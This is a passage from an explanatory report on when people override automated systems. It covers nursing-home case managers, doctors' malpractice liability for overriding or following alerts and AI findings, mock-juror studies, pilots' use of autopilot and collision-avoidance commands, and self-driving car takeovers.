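Differences in what staff knew could explain much of the gap in override rates between Allegheny County and the two European systems. Allegheny County's hotline workers had the caller's account, which the score left out. Polish advisers and Spanish police officers had typed in the answers that their software used, so they often had little to add beyond a personal impression. If that is right, the European rates of 0.58% and 5% are low partly because staff had few grounds for disagreeing, and Allegheny County's approval rule would have mattered less than what its workers knew.

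That explanation doesn't fit naviHealth, whose case managers spoke to patients and nursing homes and could see that someone was unable to climb the stairs at home. Trust in the algorithm doesn't explain their behaviour either. One of them told STAT about being instantly sceptical of a 17-day projection for a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure and kidney disease. Trust may matter more among new nurses. A Michigan nurse who trains others told the Wall Street Journal that younger colleagues often believe the algorithm over their own observations, according to a summary in Becker's Hospital Review.

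Time pressure is harder to rule out. The same naviHealth case manager had 27 patients, and 40 in one recent week, and said it was impossible to process everything correctly. Someone that busy might accept the projected date even without an adherence target.

The company's own data could help to show whether case managers stick to the projection because they are short of time or because they are worried about the target. A case manager who is only short of time should stick to it whether patients need longer or shorter stays, so some patients would stay until the projected date although they were ready to leave sooner. One who is worried about the target would resist only the longer stays, because shorter ones help her to meet it. Patients' own wish to go home would complicate the comparison, so it would need to cover the same case managers before and after the target fell from 3% to 1%.

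Until November 2023, naviHealth also had strict rules on which requests for nursing-home care its frontline staff could approve before a stay began. That month, managers suddenly told them to use more discretion. "You tied our hands so tight", one employee told STAT about the old rules. Researchers could have tested how much the rules held staff back by comparing approvals before and after the change, but naviHealth said it did not know its denial rates.

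## Legal liability for overriding and for failing to override

A patient harmed after an override can sue the doctor, whatever the hospital's managers think of the decision. The case will usually be a claim of negligence, which is a demand for compensation and not a criminal charge like the one against the Tennessee nurse. Ridgely and Greenberg (2012), in *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability*, list four things that an American patient has to prove:

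1. The doctor owed the patient a duty of care.
2. The doctor breached that duty by falling below the standard of care.
3. The patient suffered harm.
4. The breach caused the harm.

Suppose a doctor overrides an interaction alert to prescribe a painkiller to a patient who takes warfarin, and the patient has a serious bleed. Duty and harm are easy to establish, so the dispute will mostly be about breach, meaning whether the doctor took the care that a reasonably careful doctor would have taken in the same situation. The law doesn't require the best possible care, and a bad outcome doesn't prove negligence. If safer painkillers had already failed and the doctor arranged regular blood tests, she may well have met the standard. The patient must also prove causation. If he would have bled just as badly without the painkiller, the override didn't cause the harm, even if it was careless.

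Lawsuits over medical errors are rarer than many people think. Ridgely and Greenberg cite research showing that most patients who suffer one never sue, and that only about one in five of those who sue wins.

### The override record as evidence

Ridgely and Greenberg argue that alert software adds to a doctor's legal risk only if it changes the standard of care or preserves evidence that the patient wouldn't otherwise have had. An override record can preserve such evidence. The patient's lawyer can use it to prove that the doctor went ahead after a warning about a drug interaction, when otherwise the lawyer might struggle to show that the doctor had thought about the interaction at all. Sharona Hoffman and Andy Podgurski, whom Ridgely and Greenberg quote, think that an ignored alert may serve as "compelling proof of physician wrongdoing".

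The log proves only that a warning appeared, and the warning may not have been worth following. Doctors override most drug alerts, and doctors in one study that Ridgely and Greenberg cite rated only one alert in nine as helpful. If nearly every competent doctor overrides a particular alert, the defence can argue that overriding it is normal practice. But the jury will hear about the one alert that mattered, probably without seeing the hundreds of useless ones from the same month.

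Ridgely and Greenberg describe a "Catch-22" in which doctors can't pay attention to every warning, yet the software compiles evidence that they ignored some. They trace the excess of warnings partly to the software companies' own fear of lawsuits. Company lawyers advise that leaving out a drug interaction could lead to a claim, so the companies warn about almost everything, and their contracts often stop hospitals from downgrading the minor warnings. By protecting themselves this way, the companies may increase the risk to the doctors who use their software.

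One proposal is to limit alerts to a shorter list of important drug interactions, endorsed by medical associations. Doctors would then see fewer useless alerts, but overriding a remaining one would probably be harder to defend in court, because the list could become part of the standard of care.

A doctor's stated reason for an override can help her, because other doctors can testify about whether it was sound, but it can also hurt her. If she wrote that she would monitor the patient and didn't, as often happened in the Harvard practices, she has put in writing what a careful doctor would have done.

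Records of AI findings raise a similar problem in radiology. Some hospitals permanently store the software's findings on the scans, according to *Radiologist burnout* (2026). Even without AI, jurors find it hard to excuse a radiologist for missing something once they can see it, as Leonard Berlin warned in a passage quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (2016). When an expert points out a tumour after the diagnosis, the defence can reply that it is obvious only in hindsight. That reply is much weaker if software marked the tumour on the day of the scan.

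### Court cases on ignored warnings

Ridgely and Greenberg searched American legal databases to find out how often such evidence had mattered. In one national collection of verdicts and settlements, a search for drug interactions returned 22 results, of which six to eight were malpractice claims against doctors over an interaction. A search for "medical malpractice" returned more than 10,000. A broader search that included terms for decision support and computerised prescribing found only two cases of any relevance, neither about a drug interaction. In one, a patient died after a computerised testing system classified a high result as an error and didn't report it, so no doctor saw the result or could have overridden the system.

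The closest precedents Ridgely and Greenberg found were two Louisiana appeals, *Jones v. Bick* and *Fournet v. Roule-Graham*. By their account, the doctors in both fell below the standard of care because they hadn't considered warnings in the *Physicians' Desk Reference*, a drug handbook. Ridgely and Greenberg reason that a court would be even more likely to blame a doctor if the warning had appeared on her screen while she was prescribing. That is plausible for a single clear warning, but less so for one among dozens of trivial ones.

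Libby Zion, a patient at a New York hospital, died in the mid-1980s. Her family alleged malpractice involving a drug interaction, and the doctors were found negligent at trial. Nobody appealed, so the case set no precedent, but the controversy led New York to limit trainee doctors' working hours, and hospitals across the country changed their rules. Doctors may likewise fear an override log because of one memorable case, even if the odds of being sued over the log are tiny.

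The search is now old, and in 2012 many American doctors didn't yet use such software. It would also have missed many private settlements, and a hospital with a damaging log has good reason to settle. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, had received its first claims with AI as a possible factor. The review doesn't specify whether the clinicians in those claims had followed the AI or overridden it.

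### How mock jurors judge a rejected recommendation

Because there are so few verdicts to study, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. Some legal scholars had predicted that jurors would favour standard care, so a doctor who followed unusual advice from an AI would risk liability. Others expected jurors to blame doctors for rejecting the AI's advice.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested these predictions on a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 American adults. They analysed 1,356 responses after exclusions, most of them for failed comprehension checks. Each participant read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a much higher one (4,500 mg), and the doctor either accepted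 or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case, whereas American jurors choose between experts hired by each side. The table gives the average ratings, and a higher rating means the doctor is less likely to be liable.

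| The AI's advice and the doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advised the standard dose, and the doctor gave it | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| AI advised the high dose, and the doctor gave it | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| AI advised the high dose, but the doctor gave the standard one | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| AI advised the standard dose, but the doctor gave the high one | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

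The difference between the first and last rows overstates the penalty for overriding, because the doctor in the last row also gave an unusual dose. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose is fairer. In 2020, Americans rated the standard dose 5.77 if the AI had advised it and 4.55 if it had not. For the high dose, the ratings were 5.09 and 3.87. Going against the AI lowered the rating by 1.22 points with either dose, while giving the high dose instead of the standard one lowered it by only 0.68.

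By 2023 the American penalty for overriding the AI had fallen to 0.42 points, about a third of its earlier size. Tacconelli and colleagues count their study as a successful replication because the four ratings were in the same order as before. The smaller penalty could reflect changing attitudes to AI or differences in how the two studies worded the question. German doctors judged every decision more leniently than the public did. They penalized overriding by 0.24 points with the standard dose and 0.76 with the high dose, but there were so few doctors that the difference could be due to chance.

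When the AI recommended the high dose, all three groups in the later study rated accepting and rejecting the advice about equally. A doctor has more to explain if the AI recommends the usual treatment and she gives something else, because she has departed from both the AI's recommendation and her profession's custom. She may still have an excellent reason, such as a fact about the patient that the software didn't have.

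Neither experiment varied whether the doctor had written down such a reason. Participants heard no expert witnesses, didn't deliberate with other jurors, and gave a rating rather than a verdict. An average of 3.87 is close to the middle of the scale, so it doesn't show that most juries would find the doctor negligent.

### When the software finds what the radiologist missed

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked a question closer to a verdict in a study published in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025. Their participants read about a radiologist whom a patient or family was suing for missing an abnormality, and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. One group of 652 people read about a brain bleed and another of 682 about lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned the members of each group to one of five versions of the case. The table shows the percentage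 who sided against the radiologist, as reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

| Version of the case | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed the abnormality too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned that 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
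| The AI found it, and jurors learned that 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In every version, the radiologist made the same mistake and it harmed the patient. In the brain-bleed case, the share of participants who sided against the radiologist was nearly 17 percentage points higher when the AI had found the bleed than when the case involved no AI. This difference is a measured example of Δ in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the extra penalty for a mistake that went against a recommendation. It is also a rough estimate of how much more likely a juror is to side against a radiologist when a stored AI finding is revealed at trial, since jurors who never learn of the finding are in much the same position as participants who read the version without AI.

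The effect on the override threshold could still be small. An increase from 56.3% to 72.9% raises the chance of losing by about 30%. If the whole cost of a wrong override rose by that much, a threshold of 50% would rise to about 56%. A radiologist should be much surer than that before she dismisses a possible brain bleed, and a threshold of 98% would rise only to about 98.5%. These figures assume she knows how jurors behave. If she thinks they are harsher than they are, her threshold will rise further.

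Telling jurors the AI's error rates helped the radiologist, especially in the brain-bleed case. Bernstein suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* that people otherwise tend to think AI is "magic" and gets everything right. But the 50% figure is a strange defence, because if half of the alarms are real, an alarm means a one-in-two chance of a brain bleed, which is a very good reason to look again. The figure seems to have worked by reminding jurors that machines make mistakes rather than by showing that this radiologist had been careful.

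A follow-up in *Nature Health* in March 2026 tested whether the order of work matters. In its scenario, a radiologist again overlooked a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage after receiving a drug that made bleeding more dangerous. Depending on the version, the radiologist read the scan either once, after seeing the AI's result, or twice, first without the AI and then with it. According to the study's preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient in the single-reading version, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) in the two-reading version.

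The second version adds both an extra reading and an opinion formed before the AI could influence it, so the study can't show which persuaded people. It also didn't examine their reasons, as Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes. Still, a fuller record could protect the person who overrides. If a hospital saves the earlier reading along with the AI's alarm and the radiologist's dismissal of it, a jury sees someone who examined the scan twice and was wrong both times, rather than someone who ignored a warning. This protection takes more of the radiologist's time, and nobody knows whether it works when the AI misses the bleed too, a limitation that AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, points out.

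### Could the law push doctors to defer to machines?

In *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) argue that overriding will become much riskier as AI improves. They assume software will eventually be clearly better than doctors at certain kinds of diagnosis, such as reading scans. Because the standard of care changes with technology, courts will then expect a careful doctor to use the software. A doctor who follows it will usually have met the standard, even if the diagnosis is wrong. A doctor who wrongly overrides it will have to explain why she trusted her own judgment over software with a better record. In the threshold formula, A falls and B rises. Froomkin and colleagues call overriding in these conditions a "terrible malpractice risk" and expect insurers to resist it.

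Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that 1,000 patients each have a scan that either shows cancer or doesn't. The software is right 95% of the time and the doctor 90%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 140 patients, with the software right on 95 and the doctor right on 45. If she always defers, 50 patients get a wrong diagnosis, compared with 100 if she always trusts herself. Deferring is therefore the better rule for a doctor who can't tell which disagreements she is right about, and the law would do some good by encouraging it. But always deferring means losing her correct answers for 45 of the 50 patients the software got wrong. She could have corrected some of those errors if she had a good reason for her doubts and wasn't afraid to act on them.

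Froomkin and colleagues also worry that if doctors stop overriding, the medical records used to train later software will consist largely of decisions made by earlier software. The earlier software's systematic mistakes may then go unnoticed, and fewer doctors will have the skill to find them.

According to a short reply on the website of Equitable Growth, an American research organisation, this is unlikely to happen soon, because doctors are still the ones who judge afterwards whether a diagnosis was right. That argument is stronger for false alarms than for missed disease. As Froomkin and colleagues point out, a surgeon who operates and finds no tumour discovers the error quickly, but a missed cancer may go unnoticed for much longer. The reply also doesn't help a doctor who has to decide today whether to risk an override.

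Berz argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that a system's being more accurate on average isn't enough to create a legal duty to rely on it. In her view, doctors should have that duty only if their institution has endorsed the system and it is transparent enough for them to make an informed judgement about the particular patient. If courts agreed, doctors could defend an override by showing that the system had given them no way to assess its advice. They would have less protection if their hospital had approved a system that provided clear explanations.

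The mock-juror studies partly support Froomkin and colleagues, because participants already penalised doctors for rejecting advice from systems that nobody had described as better than a doctor. Tobia and colleagues see their result as good news because it suggests the law won't stop doctors from using helpful AI. But a penalty for overriding encourages doctors to accept bad advice as well as good.

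Froomkin and colleagues consider a rule under which overriding the software would count as malpractice only if it was grossly negligent, while failing to override when necessary would still count as ordinary negligence. They expect that doctors would then override more freely, and that some patients would lose the benefit of a correct diagnosis from the software. They prefer a standard of care that requires both the software and a meaningful review by a doctor. A doctor who overrode would have to show that her decision was reasonable, but a patient couldn't win merely by proving that the doctor had disagreed with the software.

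### Liability for following wrong advice

A doctor who follows the software can also lose in court. Ridgely and Greenberg conclude that relying on alert software is no defence to negligence, because courts assume that doctors use their own judgement. A doctor who follows bad advice that a careful doctor would have questioned is likely to be liable, even if the error was in the software company's database. The company may escape liability. Under American law, a drug manufacturer can usually meet its duty to patients by warning the prescribing doctor, and Ridgely and Greenberg think it reasonable to assume similar protection for software makers.

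*The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2020), which covers the UK and Ireland, likewise describes courts as reluctant to hold developers liable for healthcare AI. Doctors elsewhere seem to expect to be held responsible themselves. In *Are physicians ready for precision antibiotic prescribing?*, a 2023 interview study in India and Singapore, one trainee said that responsibility stays with clinicians unless they are forced to follow the software, "because we can choose to follow, or we can choose to override". Some of the doctors thought a hospital should share liability if it made the system mandatory.

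Even Froomkin and colleagues, who expect the law to favour the machine, say that a doctor would be negligent to rely on a diagnosis that any reasonable doctor could see was absurd. In the *NEJM AI* study, agreeing with the AI gave the radiologist only limited protection. When both missed the brain bleed, half of the participants still sided against the radiologist. That share fell to about a third when participants also learned that the AI's all-clears were 99% reliable, so a well-documented system may better protect the people who follow it.

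Whether liability encourages or discourages overriding therefore depends on which mistake harms someone badly enough to sue. With brain scans, that mistake is missing a bleed, because needless tests rarely lead to malpractice suits. A radiologist worried about lawsuits should accept the AI's alarms and override its all-clears whenever she is in doubt.

A doctor can injure a patient by wrongly overriding a drug alert or by wrongly following one. If any of the four patients who missed a drug or got it late in the Philadelphia blocking trial had been harmed, they could have argued that the doctor should have insisted on prescribing it.

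### Do doctors override less because they fear being sued?

The evidence that fear of lawsuits changes how often doctors override is weak. No experiment seems to have changed clinicians' exposure to lawsuits and then counted their overrides. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a 2025 review of research on doctors' attitudes to AI, found only three studies that dealt with malpractice and four with liability.

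For *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, Stroud, Curtis and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 psychiatrists and 21 family doctors in one American health system about invented cases. The doctors were wary of the legal risk if they didn't act on an AI recommendation, for example when software had flagged a patient as a suicide risk. But the tools were imagined, and interviews can't show what the doctors would do with a real patient.

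Other surveys suggest the opposite. In the studies covered by the 2025 review, most doctors said they would rely on their own judgement or a colleague's if an AI disagreed with them. Many may not know what the law requires of them. In *Perceptions on artificial intelligence among anaesthesia and intensive care professionals*, an international survey published in 2026, only 41.6% felt that responsibilities and liabilities were clear. People who are unsure of the rules may fear liability more than they need to, or may not fear it at all.

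Doctors' responses to drug alerts are evidence against a strong general effect. In the studies that Ridgely and Greenberg review, doctors overrode 88% to 89% of alerts, even though the software records overrides. Doctors in another study considered a similar share of alerts unhelpful (eight in nine). This weakly suggests that doctors were simply ignoring the alerts they thought useless, though the two figures come from different places. Radiologists may also behave differently, because an alarm about a possible brain bleed is harder to dismiss as a nuisance, and the patient is more likely to sue if the radiologist overrides a correct one.

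Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, believes that disagreeing with AI has become too risky for radiologists, and that patients suffer anxiety and unnecessary tests as a result. The mock jurors' answers make this a reasonable prediction, but they aren't evidence that radiologists order more tests. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the idea that AI leads to more defensive testing an untested hypothesis.

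The law may affect overrides indirectly. Tacconelli and colleagues doubt that doctors choose treatments by predicting how a court would rule, but suggest that malpractice rules can influence them through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers. A nurse who has never thought about a lawsuit may still need a doctor's permission to override an alert because her hospital adopted that rule on its lawyers' advice.

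## Aviation: recorded flights and protection from punishment

Airlines record what their pilots do in much more detail than hospitals record what nurses do, but laws and union agreements often limit how anyone can use the recordings. naviHealth monitored its case managers without giving them this kind of protection. Aviation can therefore suggest whether people still hesitate to override a machine when they have less reason to fear the recordings.

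### What an airliner records

An airliner carries two recorders that can survive a crash. One stores measurements such as speed, height and the position of the controls, and the other stores the sounds in the cockpit. Investigators use them after accidents and serious incidents, so nobody examines the recordings from most flights.

Flight data monitoring, an airline's routine analysis of recorded data from ordinary flights, uses similar measurements. A quick access recorder stores them for easy download. Software then searches every flight for values outside limits the airline has chosen, such as a speed more than 15 knots above target at 500 feet. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for flying, requires this monitoring for airliners over 27 tonnes. It is voluntary in the United States, as the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration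 (FAA), explains in *Flight Operational Quality Assurance*. The title is the FAA's name for such programmes.

The software flags deviations, not overrides. It normally doesn't flag a pilot who switches off the autopilot and flies a smooth approach by hand, but it does flag one who lets the autopilot bring the aircraft in too fast. This kind of monitoring can raise B, the cost of a wrong override in the threshold formula, but unlike a reason field, it doesn't add k to every override.

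In a typical American programme, analysts work with data that has no names attached. Only a gatekeeper, usually a pilot from the union, can match a flagged flight to its crew. The gatekeeper can phone the pilots and ask what happened without identifying them to their managers. At other airlines, the safety department contacts the pilots directly.

The recorder shows what the aircraft did but not why, so airlines also collect written reports from pilots. AVweb's *FOQA* contrasts the objective data from recorders with these subjective accounts. Pilots can decide whether to send a voluntary report and what to put in it, but they have no such choice about the data the recorder collects.

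### Who may use the data against a pilot

According to AVweb, people strongly resisted monitoring because they feared that the FAA would use the data to punish pilots, that the public would get hold of it, or that lawyers would obtain it for civil lawsuits. American rules mostly address the first two fears. In its 2001 regulation, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program*, the FAA promises not to use data from an approved programme in enforcement action against an airline or its employees. The U.S. Code also limits disclosure of the data.

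The FAA's promise doesn't cover criminal or deliberate acts. That exception is presumably meant for people who break rules on purpose, but a pilot who switches off an autopilot always does so deliberately, and she may not be sure how the FAA would see it. The promise also binds only the FAA, so American pilots depend on their unions' agreements for protection from discipline by their airlines.

Written reports have similar protection. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* bars the agency from using pilots' reports to NASA for enforcement, except when the reports concern accidents or criminal offences.

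European law goes further by restricting employers too. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) is based on a just culture, in which staff are not punished for decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but gross negligence and wilful violations are not tolerated. This is close to judging an override by what the person knew at the time, so a pilot who took over from the autopilot for a sensible reason should not be punished even if she turned out to be wrong.

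The regulation requires pilots to report certain dangerous events within 72 hours and encourages voluntary reports of other events. Employers should not penalise staff on the basis of these reports unless the reported conduct was wilful or showed serious disregard of an obvious risk. A pilot who intentionally fails to make a required report can lose this protection, so not reporting is riskier for her than reporting.

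Despite this protection, national criminal law can still allow a prosecution, and an injured passenger can still sue. The regulation mainly protects people who appear in reports, although separate EU rules require airlines to run their flight data monitoring without punishing pilots. ICAO's Annex 19 asks countries to keep voluntarily reported safety data out of disciplinary, civil and criminal proceedings. It allows exceptions for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and crime, and for cases where a national authority decides that the needs of justice outweigh the harm to safety.

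### More reports, but not necessarily different flying

Reporting increased after the European rules took effect. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020), the EU's central database received just over 200,000 reports in 2015 and 291,458 in 2019, an increase of about 45%. Protection may have contributed, but the regulation also made more organisations set up reporting systems, and air traffic grew over the same period, so it is unclear how much of the increase was due to protection.

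Many pilots may also have had less protection than the regulation promised. The Commission found that 11 countries had not appointed a body to enforce the just culture rules. In small companies, colleagues could often work out who was involved in an event even with the names removed.

The Commission also found that the accident rate fell from 3.5 per million flights before the regulation to 1.3 after it. It concluded that the regulation had probably helped, but that nobody could separate its effect from those of other safety measures. Neither the accident rate nor the number of reports shows how often pilots overrode automation. Pilots who feel safe reporting a mistake may still be reluctant to risk making one by overriding the automation.

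No published study seems to compare similar pilots with and without flight data monitoring, or the same pilots before and after an airline stopped punishing them for what the data showed. Holding pilots accountable didn't change their performance in the 1998 simulator experiment, but the experimenters varied what they told the pilots, not what their airlines recorded.

An airline without monitoring has no routine data on how often its pilots take over, which makes the effect of introducing monitoring hard to study. Researchers could avoid this problem by studying an airline that already monitors its flights but transfers access to the data from managers to a union gatekeeper. They could then use the recordings to compare how often pilots switched off the autopilot before and after the change.

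### Switching off the autopilot

Pilots usually switch off the autopilot to land or to practice, not because it has made a mistake. Flying by hand at these times affects whether they can correct a mistake later. A pilot who rarely does it may hesitate to take over when the autopilot fails, because she has good reason to doubt that she would do better.

The largest survey on the subject is the *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report* (2020) by the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body. It drew responses from 5,650 pilots. Of the 3,452 who answered a question about switching off the autopilot, 37% had at some point been reluctant to do so. The reasons they gave included tiredness, bad weather, busy airspace and lack of practice.

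Some pilots also blamed monitoring and the punishment that could follow. One wrote that "FDM [flight data monitoring] is used to punish pilots". Another thought monitoring was probably the main reason many pilots no longer flew by hand, because they wanted to avoid an email or phone call from the safety department. A third said his airline had sacked many pilots over the previous 15 years and that the rest used the automation as a result.

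These comments show that some pilots feel deterred, but not how many. IATA never asked directly about monitoring, and did not include it in the eight possible causes of declining manual skills that it had pilots rank. It also asked pilots when they would avoid flying by hand, and sorted the answers into categories designed for classifying accidents. Adverse weather had 1,620 mentions and fatigue 567, while "operation pressure" had none. But one pilot answered, "Always as per company policy and culture", so the categories evidently missed some of the pressure that pilots described.

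IATA also asked pilots about a more urgent situation, in which they lost track of what was happening while the autopilot was on, and 79% preferred to leave the automation on. Among those who explained why, 96% wanted to reduce their workload, 6% lacked confidence in their manual flying and 9% had other reasons. These other reasons were mainly about company policy and its consequences, so at most about 9% gave a reason that could include fear of the company. This limit is rough because the pilots described what they would prefer to do rather than what they had done, and some may not have mentioned a fear that they found embarrassing.

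Airline policy is another explanation. About 57% of the European pilots who answered said their airline allowed manual flying without limits, compared with 13% of those in the Middle East and North Africa. A ban on manual flying will reduce it even if nothing is recorded, and an airline with strict rules may also use the recorder to enforce them. A survey therefore can't easily separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the monitoring.

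A more recent survey suggests that the concern persists. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports on a survey of training heads and chief pilots at 23 airlines. One comment described pilots' fear of showing up in the monitoring data as "quite high" and said it limited their manual flying. This is weaker evidence than the IATA survey because the respondents were managers describing other people's fears. The researchers planned a completely anonymous survey for 2026.

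The fear makes sense even if an airline flags only deviations. Suppose a pilot flies 100 approaches a year. The software would flag one if she left the autopilot on until just before landing, and four if she flew them all by hand from 10,000 feet. If a flag leads only to a friendly phone call, she may decide that the practice is worth three extra calls a year. If one flag in ten leads to a warning letter, hand flying will bring her about one extra letter every three years. The recorder captures her extra deviations but not the skill she keeps by practising, so a manager who looks only at flags will think she should use the autopilot more.

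Some of the hand flying that monitoring discourages may have been unsafe. FlightGlobal reports that European opponents of hand flying with passengers on board cite airlines' monitoring data, which show more unstable and abandoned approaches when airlines allow it. In the IATA survey, however, pilots generally blamed their unstable approaches on other causes, such as poor planning, late instructions from air traffic control and mistakes with the automation. The recorded data are better evidence of how often hand flying goes wrong than pilots' memories are. But a count of unstable approaches can't show whether pilots who practise hand flying will cope better when the autopilot fails.

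Lack of practice appears to be a problem. Halldale describes an analysis of one airline outside Europe in which 25 to 30% of pilots used the rudder heavily after switching off the autopilot during an approach. This was poor technique, though the landings weren't necessarily bad. IATA recommends that airlines keep monitoring manual flying without punishing pilots for the results, and encourage pilots to practise in suitable conditions.

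### Abandoning an unstable approach

An aircraft should be on the right path, at the right speed and ready to land by the time it descends to a set height. If it isn't, the approach is unstable, and airlines generally require the pilots to go around, climbing away and trying again. A go-around departs from the plan to land, but it isn't always an override of automation, because the pilot may be flying by hand. It is still a useful comparison because flight data monitoring can flag an unstable approach whether or not the pilots abandon it.

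Pilots rarely abandon unstable approaches, even though the policy requires it. About 4% of approaches are unstable, and only around 3% of those end in a go-around, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017).

The figures come from the announcement of *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017). According to AIN (2017), an aviation news service, the study found problems both in pilots' decisions and in how managers oversaw go-arounds. Greg Marshall, a vice president of the foundation, said that management needed to be engaged and policies needed to be realistic.

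This report predicted earlier that an employer can remove most of the deterrent by recording acceptances as closely as overrides. An airline that monitors its flights can see both the pilots who went around and those who should have but didn't. But recording both won't balance the incentives unless the airline acts on what it sees. If managers ignore an unstable approach that ends in a safe landing but ask about the fuel and delay after a go-around, continuing is still the easier choice for a pilot.

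The low rate can also be explained without fear of the airline's reaction. Most unstable approaches end safely, so pilots may learn from experience that continuing is fine. Some deviations are small, and a pilot may expect to correct them within seconds. The Flight Safety Foundation also warns on its *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* page that go-arounds have risks of their own, though it calls failure to go around the leading risk factor in approach and landing accidents. Many of the 3,880 landings in the example may have been reasonable, but the policy exists because pilots can't reliably tell in advance which ones will go wrong.

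### Obeying collision-avoidance commands

Pilots should almost never override the system that prevents collisions in the air. If two aircraft get dangerously close, it can tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss aviation regulator FOCA, explains that pilots must obey immediately, even if air traffic control has told them otherwise. In 2002 a Russian airliner had already begun to descend on a controller's instruction when its system told the crew to climb. The crew kept descending and hit a cargo plane whose crew had followed their own system's command to descend. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

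Pilots still disobey automated commands on recorded flights, even though this is a setting where it would be welcome if recording made people less willing to override. Fortune (2015) reported on a study of more than 800 flights by EUROCONTROL, the agency that coordinates air traffic control across Europe. About 25% of pilots failed to take the correct evasive action, and the share rose to 36% when the system issued a further command.

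A later EUROCONTROL study, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), used a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace. It examined 1,176 commands that lasted at least eight seconds and measured compliance in two ways. The strict method checked only whether the aircraft was climbing or descending at the required rate. The other also allowed for the time a pilot needs to react and change the aircraft's direction.

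| Time after the command | Correct by the strict method | Correct by the other method | Right direction but too weak, by the other method | All other responses, by the other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 37.9% | 55.0% | 31.4% | 13.6% |
| 12 seconds | 55.1% | 53.7% | 28.4% | 17.9% |

A pilot can respond correctly and still fail under the strict method. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute when the system issues an instruction to descend at the same rate. International guidance allows five seconds to react and then calls for a firm change of direction. A pilot who follows this guidance exactly will have only just stopped climbing after eight seconds.

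Even by the other method, pilots followed only a little over half of the commands correctly. Some moved in the right direction but too slowly, which isn't an override. The overrides are among the remaining 14 to 18% of cases, in which pilots didn't respond, did the opposite or overreacted.

Pilots reported a similar figure. In the *TCAS RA Survey*, about 15% of pilots who had received a command said they had been involved in an event in which the crew did not follow it. The survey had 3,800 responses and covered the five years ending in 2017. Its figure is a share of pilots and the other is a share of commands, so they aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that much of the poor compliance in the radar data came from slow or weak responses that pilots wouldn't have thought of as disobedience.

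According to a EUROCONTROL summary, the most common reason given for not following a command was that the pilot could see the other aircraft (45% of cases). These pilots apparently trusted their eyes more than the machine. They may have thought they could justify the decision if asked, in which case a record would do little to deter them.

Monitoring may still have an effect. Michalski and Drozdowski didn't investigate why pilots failed to comply, and their radar data can't show which airlines checked their crews' responses. They found that airline pilots generally complied better than pilots of business jets, cargo aircraft or military aircraft. Many business jets are below the 27-tonne limit for compulsory monitoring, so this could mean that monitoring helps. But large cargo aircraft are above the limit, and airlines may also train their crews better.

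Michalski and Drozdowski urge operators to monitor how their crews respond and give them feedback. IATA's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* gives guidance on doing this with flight data monitoring. Recordings from the aircraft would have been more precise than radar, but they are hard for researchers to obtain, partly because of legal and commercial restrictions. The confidentiality that protects pilots therefore makes it harder to find out whether monitoring changes how they fly.

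## Driving: counted takeovers and records of who was in control

Airlines keep their pilots' data confidential, but until 2026 California published a yearly count of how often humans took over from each company's self-driving test cars. Publishing these counts can give a company a reason to want fewer takeovers. Cars also store records that police and courts can use to work out who was in control before a crash, so a driver may have to answer for what happened after she took over.

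### Supervising a car that drives itself

How closely a person has to watch the road depends on the system. Driving assistance steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver must supervise it at all times. Automated driving does all the driving in certain conditions, such as motorway traffic. While a company is still developing such a system, a paid test driver usually sits behind the wheel and supervises it constantly. Some finished systems let the driver look away until the car signals that she must take over. Engineers call this driver a fallback user.

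In a takeover, the driver takes control back from the car, usually by braking, steering or pressing a button. It is an override only if the car hadn't signalled the driver to take over, although the car may record a disengagement either way.

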